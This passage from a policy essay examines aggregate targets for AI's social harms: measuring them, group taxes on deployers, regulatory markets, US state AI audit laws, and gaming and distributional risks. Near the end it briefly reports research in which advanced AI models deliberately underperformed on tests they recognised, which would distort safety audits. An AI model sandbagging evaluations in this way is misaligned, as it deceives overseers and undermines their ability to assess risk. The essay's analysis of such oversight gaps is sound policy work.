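The researchers tested the idea in a simulation of 200 runs, each with 300 steps. At every step the monitors saw 400 decisions in eight categories, one of them prohibited. Half of the runs were normal. In the other half, decisions shifted among the seven permitted categories for 70 steps and then moved into the prohibited one. A violation occurred when prohibited decisions passed 10 percent. The new monitor typically raised the alarm 65 steps before the violation, while one that only counted prohibited decisions gave 12 steps of warning. Both were set to give false alarms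 in at most 5 percent of normal runs.

The timing test requires an early warning, but the researchers built this one into the simulation by making harmless changes come first. They say the result doesn't show that their monitor is better in general. If agents moved straight to prohibited decisions, most of the advantage would probably disappear. In a real bank, a recession or a new type of customer could also change the pattern of decisions without anything being wrong.

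The monitor can also miss serious harm. Suppose a bank expects to approve 60 percent of applicants in each of two equally large groups, but its agents approve 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other. The overall approval rate is still 60 percent, so if the monitor tracks only approvals and refusals, its score stays at 1. If it tracks the two groups separately, the score falls to about 0.97. If the expected figures come from years of discriminatory lending, agents that continue the discrimination will get a perfect score.

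De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues set conditions for their approach that resemble the tests for counting and timing. The collective limit must be a statistic that someone can monitor accurately and early enough to prevent serious harm. If that is impossible, they say, a bank should narrow the system or not use it. Their monitor also covers only one institution, so it can't detect people whom every bank refuses.

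### Public monitoring and the limits of what a regulator can see

Smuha proposes that a new or existing EU agency gather independent information on AI's effects on society, as the European Environment Agency does for the environment with the help of national agencies. This would give policymakers figures that don't come from the companies concerned. If the agency had a legal right to data, it could also obtain the mileage, usage records and agent registers that researchers lack.

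She acknowledges that an interest such as the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill. She suggests breaking it into more concrete parts, as existing rule-of-law indices do. For example, an agency could measure how often courts overturn decisions made with AI and how long people wait for a human review. But to combine these parts into an index, the agency would have to choose how much weight to give each one. If fewer decisions were overturned while waiting times doubled, the index could go up or down depending on the weights.

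A more radical objection is that AI is too large and spread out for any agency to see. In *Governing Hyperobjects*, the economist Potts (2025) borrows the term "hyperobject" from the philosopher Timothy Morton, who uses it for things, such as global warming, that are so spread out in time and space that people encounter only parts of them. Potts argues that regulating something requires a position outside it and a good model of how it works, and that a regulator of AI has neither because AI is tangled up with so many computers, institutions and decisions. Potts therefore thinks attempts to make AI legible to the state will fail, and prefers rules built into the technology, such as contracts that computers enforce automatically.

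The examples in the essay weaken this conclusion. Nobody can see the whole climate, but governments measure emissions and the EU has capped a large part of its own. Potts also explains regulation using the example of a central bank that watches inflation and adjusts interest rates. The bank is part of the economy it regulates and tracks it mostly through statistics such as a price index. A target for AI's total effect needs one good enough number, not a complete picture of AI, and Potts accepts that models can recover part of what people can't observe directly.

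The objection is stronger against a single figure for everything AI does to society. Road injuries, stolen money and lost trust have no common unit, and nobody will have thought to count some effects. Some of the instruments also rely on AI, such as Claude's labels for Clio's groups and the detector for AI-written text. If the model that sorts the evidence misses a type of harm, the total will omit it too.

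### Five effects compared

Lending disparities are easier to measure than most other social effects, because lenders record every application and decision. American mortgage lenders already report applicants' race and sex to the government. To estimate AI's contribution, a regulator could compare how disparities change at lenders that adopt AI with how they change over the same period at lenders that don't. But approval rates can mislead. If a lender's new software makes loans easier to get for people with little credit history, applications from that group might rise from 100 to 200 and approvals from 60 to 100. The approval rate would fall from 60 to 50 percent even though 40 more people got loans.

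Statistical offices publish employment figures every month or quarter, but they don't record why a job disappeared. A company that uses AI instead of hiring graduates has no layoffs to count, and a company in trouble may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Suppose AI eliminates 100,000 jobs in a year and creates 60,000. The net loss of 40,000 would be very hard to detect in a country where the business cycle can change employment by 300,000.

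Democratic trust is the hardest of the five to measure. When pollsters interview 1,000 people each year, the margin of error on the change is about 4 percentage points, so they would probably miss a fall of 2 points. They would need to interview about 4,800 people a year to bring the margin down to 2 points. A larger survey still wouldn't identify the cause of a fall. People who never use AI live among those who do and see the same election campaigns, so there is no obvious unaffected group to use for comparison.

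| Effect | Can someone count it? | Is exposure to AI known? | Is there a baseline without AI? | Do results arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road injuries involving driverless cars | Yes, operators must report crashes | For Waymo, but not for its competitors | Good, while people still drive on the same streets | Within months for injuries, but years for deaths |
| Cybercrime losses | The level is very uncertain, though an index could show change | Mostly not, because criminals hide it | Weak | Perhaps yearly, with a regular survey |
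| Lending disparities | Yes, where lenders record applicants' groups | Lenders know, but regulators may not | Fair, if similar lenders adopt AI at different times | Quickly inside a bank, more slowly for a country |
| Job losses | Total employment, but not jobs lost to AI | Partly, through surveys of employers | Weak, because the business cycle hides the effect | Totals do, but explanations may take years |
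| Damage to democratic trust | Only roughly, through surveys | Poorly, since AI also affects people who don't use it | Very weak | Probably not |

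## Who must act when a collective target is missed

Even if a government could measure AI's total effect, a target would bind nobody until someone had a duty to meet it. Suppose a country sets a limit of 1,000 harmful actions a day by AI agents, and a million deployers together cause 1,300. The average deployer causes about one every two years. If it stopped using AI, the total would hardly change, so each deployer can truthfully say that its conduct doesn't decide whether the country meets the target.

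### Why a shared bill fails

The government could make deployers share the cost of the damage. Suppose there are 100 deployers, each unit of harm costs society $1 million, and the regulator can see only the total harm. If the regulator splits the bill equally, each deployer pays $10,000 per unit. A deployer that spent $200,000 to prevent one unit would save only $10,000 on its own bill, so it would lose $190,000, even though society would be $800,000 better off.

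Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that this problem affects any group whose members share only a joint result. Suppose the members of a team produce an output *x*, which everyone can see, but nobody can see how hard each member works. Member *i* receives a share *s*ᵢ(*x*). The team does best if each member keeps working until a little more effort costs as much as it adds to the output. But a member who receives only part of the added output will stop sooner. To give everyone the full incentive, each share has to grow by a dollar whenever the output grows by a dollar:

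*s*ᵢ′(*x*) = 1 for every member

A team that balances its budget divides exactly what it produces, so its members' shares of an extra dollar must add up to one dollar. The shares can't all equal one dollar unless the team has only one member. Border points out in *Moral hazard in teams* that this argument covers only smooth sharing rules, and that ruling out rules with sudden jumps takes a longer proof.

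Rasmusen (1987) found an exception when the members dislike risk. A contract can then balance the budget and still give everyone the right incentives, provided the members are wealthy enough or dislike risk enough. A regulator could hardly count on a million deployers meeting those conditions. Otherwise, somebody outside the group has to collect or pay out the difference.

### Charging everyone for the total

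Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, an early version of a well-known 1988 article, gave this role to the state. Because a regulator can rarely trace the pollution in a river to one farm, Segerson proposed that every farm pay

*T* = *t*(*x* − *x̄*) + *k*

where *x* is the measured pollution, *x̄* is the target and *t* is a tax rate. The fixed penalty *k* applies only when pollution exceeds the target. When pollution is below the target, the first term is negative and the farm receives a subsidy. Economists call this an ambient tax because it depends on the state of the river.

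If *k* is zero and each unit does the same damage, the right tax rate is the damage from one unit. In the example, each of the 100 deployers would pay $1 million for every unit above the target, so the state would collect $100 million for $1 million of harm. Because each deployer faces the full cost of its own decisions, the one that can prevent a unit for $200,000 will do so.

If the state sets the target at the average level that careful deployers would reach, taxes in bad years and subsidies in good years roughly cancel out. But the payments in any one year can be very large. If bad luck pushes the total five units above the target, every deployer owes $5 million, even if all of them were careful. In an equally lucky year, the state pays each deployer the same amount because, as Segerson notes, each polluter gets credit for the whole group's reduction.

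The state could avoid paying subsidies by using only the fixed penalty. A deployer would then buy a safeguard only if it cost less than the expected penalty it avoided. If a $200,000 safeguard lowers the chance of a miss by 0.1 percentage points, the penalty has to be at least $200 million per deployer to make the safeguard worth buying. The penalty would have to be even larger if each deployer had less influence on the total.

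Deployers may also act together, which changes how they respond to a given tax. Since one unit of harm costs society $1 million, they should ideally spend up to that amount to prevent it.

| | Bill divided equally | Everyone pays in full |
|---|---|---|
| Charge per deployer for one unit | $10,000 | $1 million |
| What the state collects for one unit | $1 million | $100 million |
| Most that a deployer acting alone would spend to prevent one unit | $10,000 | $1 million |
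| Most that all 100 acting together would spend to prevent one unit | $1 million | $100 million |

The full charge works if deployers act alone, and the divided charge works if they act together. Deployers who act alone under the divided charge do almost nothing, while those who act together under the full charge spend up to a hundred times too much, perhaps by withdrawing services that people need.

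### Experiments with group taxes

Laboratory experiments fit this pattern well. Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008), in *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*, tested two forms of the full tax. Participants' emissions came close to the best level for society when they couldn't communicate, but fell considerably below it when they could. Sarr (2021), in *Is the Average Pigouvian Tax Robust*, describes the same team's test of a tax divided by the number of firms. Participants in that test could talk freely but couldn't make binding promises, and their emissions did not differ significantly from the best level.

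Subsidies did badly in the experiment reported in *Efficiency of nonpoint source pollution instruments* (Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas, 2005). A group fine worked fairly well, and a group tax without subsidies was very efficient and reliable. But when participants also received money for low pollution, they ended up worse off overall than with no regulation, and the results were very erratic. This counts against the version of Segerson's tax whose payments would balance out over time.

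Suter and Vossler (2014), in *Towards an Understanding of the Performance of Ambient Tax Mechanisms*, ran an experiment with students and with dairy farmers in upstate New York. Both groups met the collective target, but compared with the students, the farmers polluted less when running small firms and tended to pollute more when running large ones. *Ambient-Based Pollution Mechanisms* also found experimentally that differences in firm size changed how groups behaved, though standard theory predicts they shouldn't. AI deployers range from one-person shops to multinational banks, so a group of them could meet its target while the small firms do more than their share.

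The evidence supports group taxes for a small number of well-informed companies. Each company has to know how its decisions affect the total and be able to afford the tax in a year when others caused the harm. If a million deployers each owed the full tax of $1 million per unit of harm, the state would collect $1 trillion per unit, and even a shop that used a chatbot to answer emails would owe $1 million. Five model providers would owe $5 million per unit in total, and they have the staff to work out what their models do. But five companies can easily coordinate, so the regulator might have to divide the tax by five.

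### Four places to put the duty

A duty to act, like a tax, can make someone answerable for a missed target. The duty could fall on governments, model providers, deployers, or the companies that run the computers and platforms that AI uses. Each can see and change a different part of AI's total effect.

A government can demand data from every company and change the rules for all of them. But it can't repair a model, it passes laws slowly, and it would often be judging its own performance. Sweden's government has the duty to act on road deaths, and slow progress has led to a new action plan but no penalty. A stricter law could require the government to publish the total every year and to announce, within three months of missing the target, what it will change and for whom.

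Model providers can act much faster. When OpenAI withdrew the update that made ChatGPT flatter people, it changed the product for all users at once. But a provider sees only how people use its own models, and it may not know what users can get those models to do. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's abilities increasingly depend on what happens after training. Users can add tools, connect several agents, or let a model use more computing power on each answer. With one such technique, a small, freely available Qwen model matched a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. Goemans and colleagues also say that wide use can produce a "collective capability" that nobody can predict from the model alone.

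Most of this team works at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if regulators looked beyond model providers. But their argument is more credible because they want to keep the duties on models and add others for systems, companies, agents and cloud computing.

Freely downloaded models limit what providers can achieve. Suppose 780 of the 1,300 harmful actions come from models that five large providers run, and 520 come from downloaded models that nobody supervises. To bring the total down to 1,000 on their own, the providers would have to cut their models' harmful actions by 38 percent. If the downloaded models caused more than 1,000 by themselves, the providers couldn't meet the target even by shutting down.

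Deployers know the most about how a system is used. An employer knows which jobs its ranking tool fills, and a hospital knows whether its doctors check the software's advice. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute recommends that deployers handle the risks of their own uses and leave systemic risks to others. It also warns that work on separate components may not reduce the harm people suffer. After Hurricane Katrina, attention to the broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood control system. That system did not address the weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure that had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths.

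Cloud companies rent out the computers that run many AI systems. They know who their customers are and how much computing each one buys, but usually not whether a customer's program is helping applicants or cheating them. They can cut off a customer entirely, but that is too crude for most problems. They also have no control over someone who runs a model at home.

Platforms such as job boards, marketplaces and payment networks are in a better position to act. A job board that handles applications to hundreds of employers could notice that every employer's software had rejected the same qualified person, which neither the employers nor the software makers can see. A payment network could slow down transfers by AI agents when losses rise. But people use several platforms, so somebody still has to combine their figures.

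| Who has the duty | Can it see the total? | Can it change the total? | A suitable duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Only if companies must give it their data | Yes, but slowly | Publish the total and respond to a miss by a deadline |
| Model providers | Only their own customers' share | A large part, quickly, but not for downloaded models | Report harms and tighten safeguards when the total is too high |
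| Deployers | Only their own use | Hardly at all, one by one | Use each system safely and keep records |
| Cloud companies | Computing time, but rarely its effects | Only by cutting off customers | Check who their large customers are |
| Platforms | Everything on their own platform | Yes, on that platform | Report patterns across companies and limit the number or speed of agents |

The government is therefore best placed to take responsibility for the total, because only it can regulate everyone else in the table. It can then give providers and platforms duties that an inspector can check. A deployer should answer for its own conduct, but it makes little sense to hold it responsible for a national figure.

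Agents from different organisations complicate this division. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, separates three situations. If one organisation governs all the agents, it can change any of them. If several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, none can fix everything alone, but the rules can give someone the power to act. On the open internet there may be no central authority, and some failures appear only across large populations of agents. Reid and colleagues try to identify who could act against each risk, and acknowledge that nobody is responsible for some of them.

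### Agent identifiers and activity logs

An agent identifier could work like a number plate, which lets the police find the driver of a dangerous car without following every car. The agent would present a code when it uses a website or deals with another agent, and a register would link that code to the deployer, the provider and the underlying model. An activity log would record what the agent did, when, with which tools, and on whose instructions. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still need to fill.

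The main benefit of tracing harmful actions to individual deployers would be to turn part of a collective problem into many individual ones. Suppose investigators could trace 900 of the 1,300 harmful actions. Each deployer could then pay for those it caused, and only the other 400 would need a collective response. At $1 million per action, a deployer that caused one traced action would owe $1 million, and the other 99 deployers would owe nothing for it.

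Combined logs would also help a regulator tell bad luck from carelessness. Holmstrom showed that comparing the members of a group is useful only for the information it yields, and here it could yield a lot. If harmful actions double in the same week at every company that uses one model, the provider has probably changed something, but if they double at only one company, the regulator should suspect that company first. The regulator can't make this comparison if companies keep their logs private and in different formats.

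Some of the harm would remain collective. If three hiring tools reject the same applicant, the logs can show all three decisions, but no single decision caused the exclusion. Logs also can't show what would have happened without AI. Criminals will avoid the register or steal other people's identifiers.

A platform can partly deal with unregistered agents by refusing them, or by letting them read pages but not make payments. These limits would be useful for a bank but much too strict for a public library's website. Detailed logs also contain a lot of information about the people an agent works for. As a compromise, companies could keep the logs and give investigators access to a random sample, plus the full record when someone reports serious harm.

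### Regulatory markets

A government that takes responsibility for the total may lack the expertise to tell companies how to reduce it. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that the government buy this expertise but keep making the political decisions itself. Hadfield was at the University of Toronto and OpenAI when the paper appeared, and Clark was at Anthropic.

In their proposal, the government first decides what regulation should achieve, for example a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve this. Every car company must hire one of these regulators but can choose which, and can switch later. The private regulator can write rules, inspect its clients and, with the government's authorisation, fine them. It might also demand live data from the cars and use machine learning to spot dangerous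 driving before a crash. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency. To keep them from competing on leniency, the government measures their clients' results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

Hadfield and Clark think that this would attract private investment in better methods of regulation and that a government could supervise five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand AI companies.

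Hadfield and Clark suggest a maximum accident rate, which doesn't cap the number of accidents, and a limit on congestion, which depends on all the cars together. The government could turn the scheme into an aggregate target by giving each of five regulators a fifth of the 1,000 permitted harmful actions and adjusting the shares whenever a client changes regulator. The five regulators would then be answerable for a million deployers. They would have data on their clients and power over them, which deployers lack with each other. A group tax on five regulators would also be far less extreme than one on everybody.

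This would work much better for accumulation than for shared faults. If an applicant approaches firms with different regulators, no regulator sees all the rejections, so the government would have to look for such cases itself.

Hadfield and Clark warn that a private regulator may go easy on its clients because it needs their business. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were protected from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government oversight. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where the US aviation authority's oversight was badly underfunded despite repeated warnings from government inspectors before the crashes. Competition between regulators may also fail if only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, because so few clients can't support several regulators.

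That last problem matters a great deal for the most advanced models, which only a few companies make. Private regulators would have a larger market among banks, employers and hospitals that use AI. A government would also have no results by which to compare regulators whose job was to prevent a rare catastrophe, whereas it can compare regulators by their clients' crashes within a year or two.

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, suggest that other commercial checks, such as insurance and auditing, could operate within regulatory markets. An insurer that charges careless deployers more gives each of them a reason to improve, without any group penalty. But Tomei and colleagues note that many companies depend on the same underlying models, so one fault could spread across industries and produce claims that are hard to price.

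### What American states have enacted

By late 2026, several American states had passed laws that use private bodies to check AI companies, but none of these laws created a regulatory market. Illinois went furthest. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), its governor signed a law on 6 July that requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements for a published safety framework, which describes how the company manages catastrophic risks. A first violation of the law can cost up to $1 million and a repeat up to $3 million.

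The developer may black out parts of the audit report to protect trade secrets or security, and DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly gives the state a right to the full version. The state could therefore struggle to check whether the auditor was strict enough, a kind of oversight that Hadfield and Clark consider essential.

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, states that nobody has to hire the AI auditors it covers. It gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for these "independent verification organizations", which must have proven expertise in assessing AI risks, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the recognised standards is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. A companion law requires a register of AI auditors by 2029 and then bars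 unregistered ones from certain audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A software industry association opposed both laws because it feared a separate Californian regime, while OpenAI supported them.

| | Hadfield and Clark's proposal | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the government set a required outcome? | Yes | No | No |
| Must companies hire a private body? | Yes | Yes, large developers from 2028 | No |
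| What can that body do? | Make rules, inspect and penalise | Audit and recommend | Assess risks and audit |
| Is there a limit on total harm? | There could be | No | No |

Independence will be difficult in all three. California lets a company pay its auditor market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That stops the company from directly buying a favorable result, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again.

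Investigations can also be expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) describes an inquiry by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, into a hack of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The inquiry used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI paid for. An investigator who can't afford the work without a developer's help isn't fully independent of the industry.

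Other American efforts were less advanced. Virginia's legislature only ordered a study of whether such organisations would be feasible, with a report due by 1 November 2026 (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act would have the federal government license verification organisations that large developers must hire, which is closer to Hadfield and Clark's idea. The separate FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and base developers' duties on their size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

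### When careful companies pay for careless ones

Suppose the 100 deployers exceed their target by three units. Under the full group tax, a deployer whose system did no harm owes $3 million, the same as the one that caused all three units. Most people would call that unfair, and a company can reasonably object to paying for something it neither did nor could have prevented. The economic justification, that the tax gives everyone the right incentive, doesn't address this objection.

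Segerson recognises part of this problem. A tax or a penalty alone cannot reward polluters who do more than their share. Combining the two would let the regulator charge these polluters a lower tax rate and adjust their fixed penalty to keep the incentive right. But the regulator would need to know who they are, and Segerson warns that charging different rates could face legal problems.

Exempting deployers that can prove they are low-risk seems fairer, but it may do less good overall. Palm-Forster, Suter and Messer (2016) tested a similar exemption in a laboratory, in a scheme that cut everyone's subsidies when the group polluted too much. Participants who adopted a particular technology kept their subsidies whatever the others did. The exemption led more participants to adopt the technology, but the net benefit to society was lower than with the group tax or with subsidy cuts that had no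 exemption. Some participants probably bought the technology for the protection even when it cost more than it was worth, and once protected they had little reason to cut pollution in other ways.

An AI regulator could reduce this problem by exempting deployers that get good results, rather than those that buy a certain product. For example, a bank might let an auditor check a random sample of its agents' decisions each year and keep its exemption only while the error rate stayed low. But a regulator that can measure every deployer's harm this well can charge each one for the harm it causes instead. Exemptions are most useful when an auditor can confirm that a deployer is well below the limit but can't measure exactly how much harm it causes. They don't suit shared faults, because a deployer with a low error rate can still have one.

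A government can also respond to a miss by tightening the rules for everyone without fining anyone, much as bank supervisors raise capital buffers during a boom. Suppose each deployer's agents may take at most 10 harmful actions per 100 million, and the limit drops to 8 after the country misses its target. A deployer with a rate of 6 already complies, but one with a rate of 9 has to improve. Most of the cost falls on the companies that cause more harm, and nobody has to prove who caused the miss.

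Careful companies still face some added expense. A deployer needs a test about 25 percent longer to be 95 percent confident that its rate is below 8 instead of 10, which burdens a small firm more than a large one. But this expense is a predictable cost of staying in business, and the government can announce in advance what will happen after a miss.

With a million deployers, the prospect of stricter rules won't make anyone more careful, since no deployer can do much to prevent them, so the reduction has to come from the rules themselves. If there are only a few large providers, the threat alone may help. Segerson and Wu (2006) studied voluntary pollution cuts backed by the threat of a group tax. In their model, polluters may meet the target at the lowest cost without the government ever imposing the tax, but whether they reliably do so depends on the tax's design and on whether it can apply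 retroactively.

Tightening a limit on AI agents works badly if the limit ignores what the agents are for. A hospital that uses agents to find urgent scans and a company that uses them to send advertisements would face the same stricter limit, though society loses much more if the hospital has to stop using them. The government could set separate limits for different uses, but it would then have to decide openly which uses matter more.

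## Gaming, unequal harm and individual rights

Even if a government could measure the total harm from AI accurately and had made someone answerable for it, an aggregate target could still go wrong. Companies and officials might improve the figure without reducing the harm. The total could fall while one group suffered more. And a low national error rate doesn't help someone the police arrest because of a software error.

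### Goodhart's law in English hospitals

The British government once tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply, and failed. The economist Charles Goodhart drew the lesson that a statistical pattern will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes" (quoted in Bevan and Hood, 2006, *What's Measured Is What Matters*). This pattern is the link between a measure and the thing it stands for. People who know that officials will judge them by a figure change their behaviour, and the figure becomes a less reliable measure of what the officials wanted to control. Goodhart's law predicts that the link will weaken, but not by how much, and it doesn't imply that targets achieve nothing.

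English hospitals provide evidence on both points. From 2001 the health department published yearly star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services. The ratings depended heavily on waiting times, and managers with poor ratings risked losing their jobs. By March 2003, hospitals in England reported almost no patients who had waited more than 12 months for a planned admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no such ratings, the figures were 10, 16 and 22 percent. The share of patients spending over four hours in English emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in spring 2004.

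Some of this improvement was fake. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff could see them within four hours. Others met a limit on trolley waits by moving the trolleys into hallways and calling them beds. In 2004–05, hospitals reported seeing 96 percent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said they had been seen that quickly. One eye clinic met its target for new patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

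Bevan and Hood couldn't tell how much of the progress was real, because nobody had systematically audited the figures. Later studies suggest that much of it was. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared England with Scotland and found that the targets cut waits for planned treatment by 13 days on average, and by much more for patients who would have waited longest. Hospitals suspended or removed some patients from their lists, but Propper and colleagues found no sign that this harmed them or that other care got worse.

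The four-hour target may even have saved lives. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) estimate that it shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced their deaths within 30 days by 14 percent. Hospitals also admitted some patients mainly to meet the target, which raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5 percent. The researchers had no comparable hospitals without the target, so they inferred its effects from the unusual number of patients who left just before four hours. Their 14 percent estimate is therefore less certain than one based on a comparison with Scotland would be.

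So hospital managers gamed the targets and patients still benefited. But waiting times are close to what patients care about, and many measures of harm from AI would be less closely tied to what people care about. If a country limited the number of qualified applicants whom every employer's software rejects, employers could meet the limit by giving everyone a five-minute interview with a chatbot. The labour ministry could also meet it by tightening its definition of "qualified".

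The ministry may be the bigger worry. A minister who has promised to meet the target can change how officials count, while one employer among thousands can hardly change the national total by falsifying its records. Bevan and Hood note that a suspicious reader could see the lack of audits in England as deliberate, since those in charge had little reason to look for bad news. An independent statistics office should therefore define and count the harm. It should survey the people affected as well as collect reports from companies, because it was a patient survey that revealed the 19-point gap in the hospitals.

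### Banks that chose favourable models

Since 2007, banks in Germany have been able to use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are. A lower estimate means the bank needs less capital. Supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time, so for several years a company could have one loan under a bank's own model and another under the older fixed rules.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) used this to compare loans to the same company. The banks' models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low, yet the banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. The published version (2022) reports that banks understated risk more when they had more to gain from it.

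A bank can do this without lying. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with little capital tend to choose less conservative methods among those the rules allow. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng report in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017) that banks understate their trading risk especially often when the whole financial system is in danger. The errors therefore don't cancel out when a regulator adds up the banks' reports.

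These banks were gaming requirements that applied to each bank separately, so the case also counts against per-system compliance. But a regulator who adds up companies' own estimates faces the same problem. If five AI developers each report 200 million dollars of expected harm, the total exactly fills a budget of 1 billion dollars. If every estimate is 30 percent too low, the true total is about 1.4 billion.

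International bank regulators responded with an output floor. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017), a bank's own models may not bring its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what the regulators' standard method gives:

counted assets = the larger of (own estimate) and (0.725 × standard estimate)

Suppose the standard method gives 100 billion euros and the bank's model gives 60 billion. The bank must count 72.5 billion. If it needs capital worth 8 percent of that, it has to hold 5.8 billion euros instead of 4.8 billion. The Bundesbank's *Basel III reform* explains that the floor limits how far a bank can lower the figure by using its own models to 27.5 percent. Banks must also publish the standard figure, so outsiders can see the difference.

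The floor applies even when a bank's model is accurate. A bank whose loans are as safe as its model predicts gets no credit for the last 12.5 billion euros and gains nothing by making those loans safer. Regulators agreed on the floor in December 2017, but Britain's version starts only on 1 January 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA final policy on implementation of Basel 3.1 standards* (2026). Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* reports that American regulators have proposed leaving out market risks that banks may still model themselves.

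Mehta expects AI laboratories to behave like the banks and borrows three safeguards for effective compute-at-risk, the proposed estimate of the damage a misaligned model could do. Any trained assessor could use standard tables to score a model's autonomy and reach, and these scores would serve as a minimum. Laboratories would publish both their own result and the standard one. Outside auditors could check the scores, and laboratories would face penalties for serious misreporting.

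Suppose a laboratory gives its model 0.4 for autonomy and 0.1 for reach, while the tables give 0.7 and 0.15. The laboratory would multiply the model's training computation by 0.04, but under the standard method, it would use 0.105. Mehta doesn't specify a percentage for AI, but if the regulator copied the one for banks, the laboratory would have to use at least 0.076. Mehta would also give less credit for safety tests of weaknesses that other testers have already explored, so that a laboratory couldn't pass by repeating easy tests.

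These are good safeguards against a laboratory that picks convenient numbers, but they depend on the tables being right. Researchers could expose the German banks because borrowers eventually defaulted, but no similar outcomes would reveal that everyone had scored autonomy too low. AI models can also distort the evidence. Mehta cites research in which advanced models deliberately did worse on tests they recognised, and an auditor who checked only the laboratory's scoring would miss that.

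### When the total falls and one group suffers more

Suppose lenders in a country adopt new software, and the government counts how many creditworthy applicants they wrongly refuse.

| | Applicants | Wrongly refused before | Wrongly refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Minority | 100,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |

The total falls by 20 percent, but a minority applicant's risk doubles from 1 to 2 percent. If the target was 8,500, the government has met it.

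A target for the total can encourage this without anyone intending to discriminate. Under the old software, removing a tenth of each group's errors would have prevented 900 wrongful refusals in the majority and 100 in the minority, so a lender or official who wants the total to fall will start with the majority. Bevan and Hood report strong allegations that some English ambulance services did something similar by moving depots from the countryside to towns. More patients got an ambulance within eight minutes, but people in rural areas waited longer. Kaminski writes that risk analysts have often treated the average adult white man as the standard person, so they may miss harm to anyone else entirely.

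Residents near American refineries and power stations have long complained that emissions trading can leave local pollution in place. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, but the chimneys that emit it also release soot and nitrogen oxides, which harm people nearby. If a refinery in a poor area buys allowances instead of cutting its emissions, total emissions stay within the cap, but the refinery's neighbours keep breathing the soot.

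The evidence from California is mixed. *Carbon Trading, Co-pollutant Emissions, and Environmental Equity* (Cushing et al., 2018) compared emissions before and after the state's carbon market began in 2013, and found that 52 percent of the regulated plants increased their emissions within the state. Neighbourhoods where emissions rose had more poor residents and more people of colour than neighbourhoods where they fell.

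*Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?* (Hernandez-Cortes and Meng, 2023) reached the opposite conclusion. The study modelled where the wind carried the pollution and compared regulated plants with unregulated ones. The pollution gap between disadvantaged areas and the rest of California had been widening before 2013, and the market narrowed it. *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?* (Fowlie, Holland and Mansur, 2012) studied an older market for nitrogen oxides around Los Angeles. Emissions at plants in that market fell about 20 percent more than at similar plants under ordinary rules, and the reductions didn't differ significantly with the income or race of the people living nearby.

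The latter two studies are better at isolating the effect of trading, because a simple before-and-after comparison also includes the effect of the economic recovery in those years. So trading doesn't seem to usually push pollution into poor areas. But a cap doesn't prevent it, and even if pollution falls by the same percentage everywhere, the dirtiest neighbourhoods will still be the most polluted.

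A government can add sub-targets for particular groups or places. In the lending example, it could require that lenders wrongly refuse no more than 1.5 percent of creditworthy applicants in either group. The new software would fail that requirement. A ceiling is safer than requiring equal rates for both groups, because lenders could equalize the rates by wrongly refusing 2 percent of the majority too, which would raise total wrongful refusals to 20,000.

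Sub-targets quickly become complicated. Five ethnic groups, two sexes, four age bands and ten regions make 400 combinations. If 8,000 wrongful refusals were spread evenly among them, each would have 20, and chance alone could change that number by 12 from one year to the next. A regulator who tested every combination at the 95 percent confidence level would get about 20 false alarms. Lenders would also have to record each applicant's ethnicity, which European privacy law restricts.

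Sub-targets for particular places also make a cap more expensive. In the earlier example of two factories, requiring equal cuts instead of allowing trading raised the cost by a third. A few sub-targets, chosen in advance for groups with a history of unfair treatment, are probably worth the extra cost. Hundreds would cost too much to justify, so some small groups will always depend on another kind of protection.

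### A good average and a wrongful arrest

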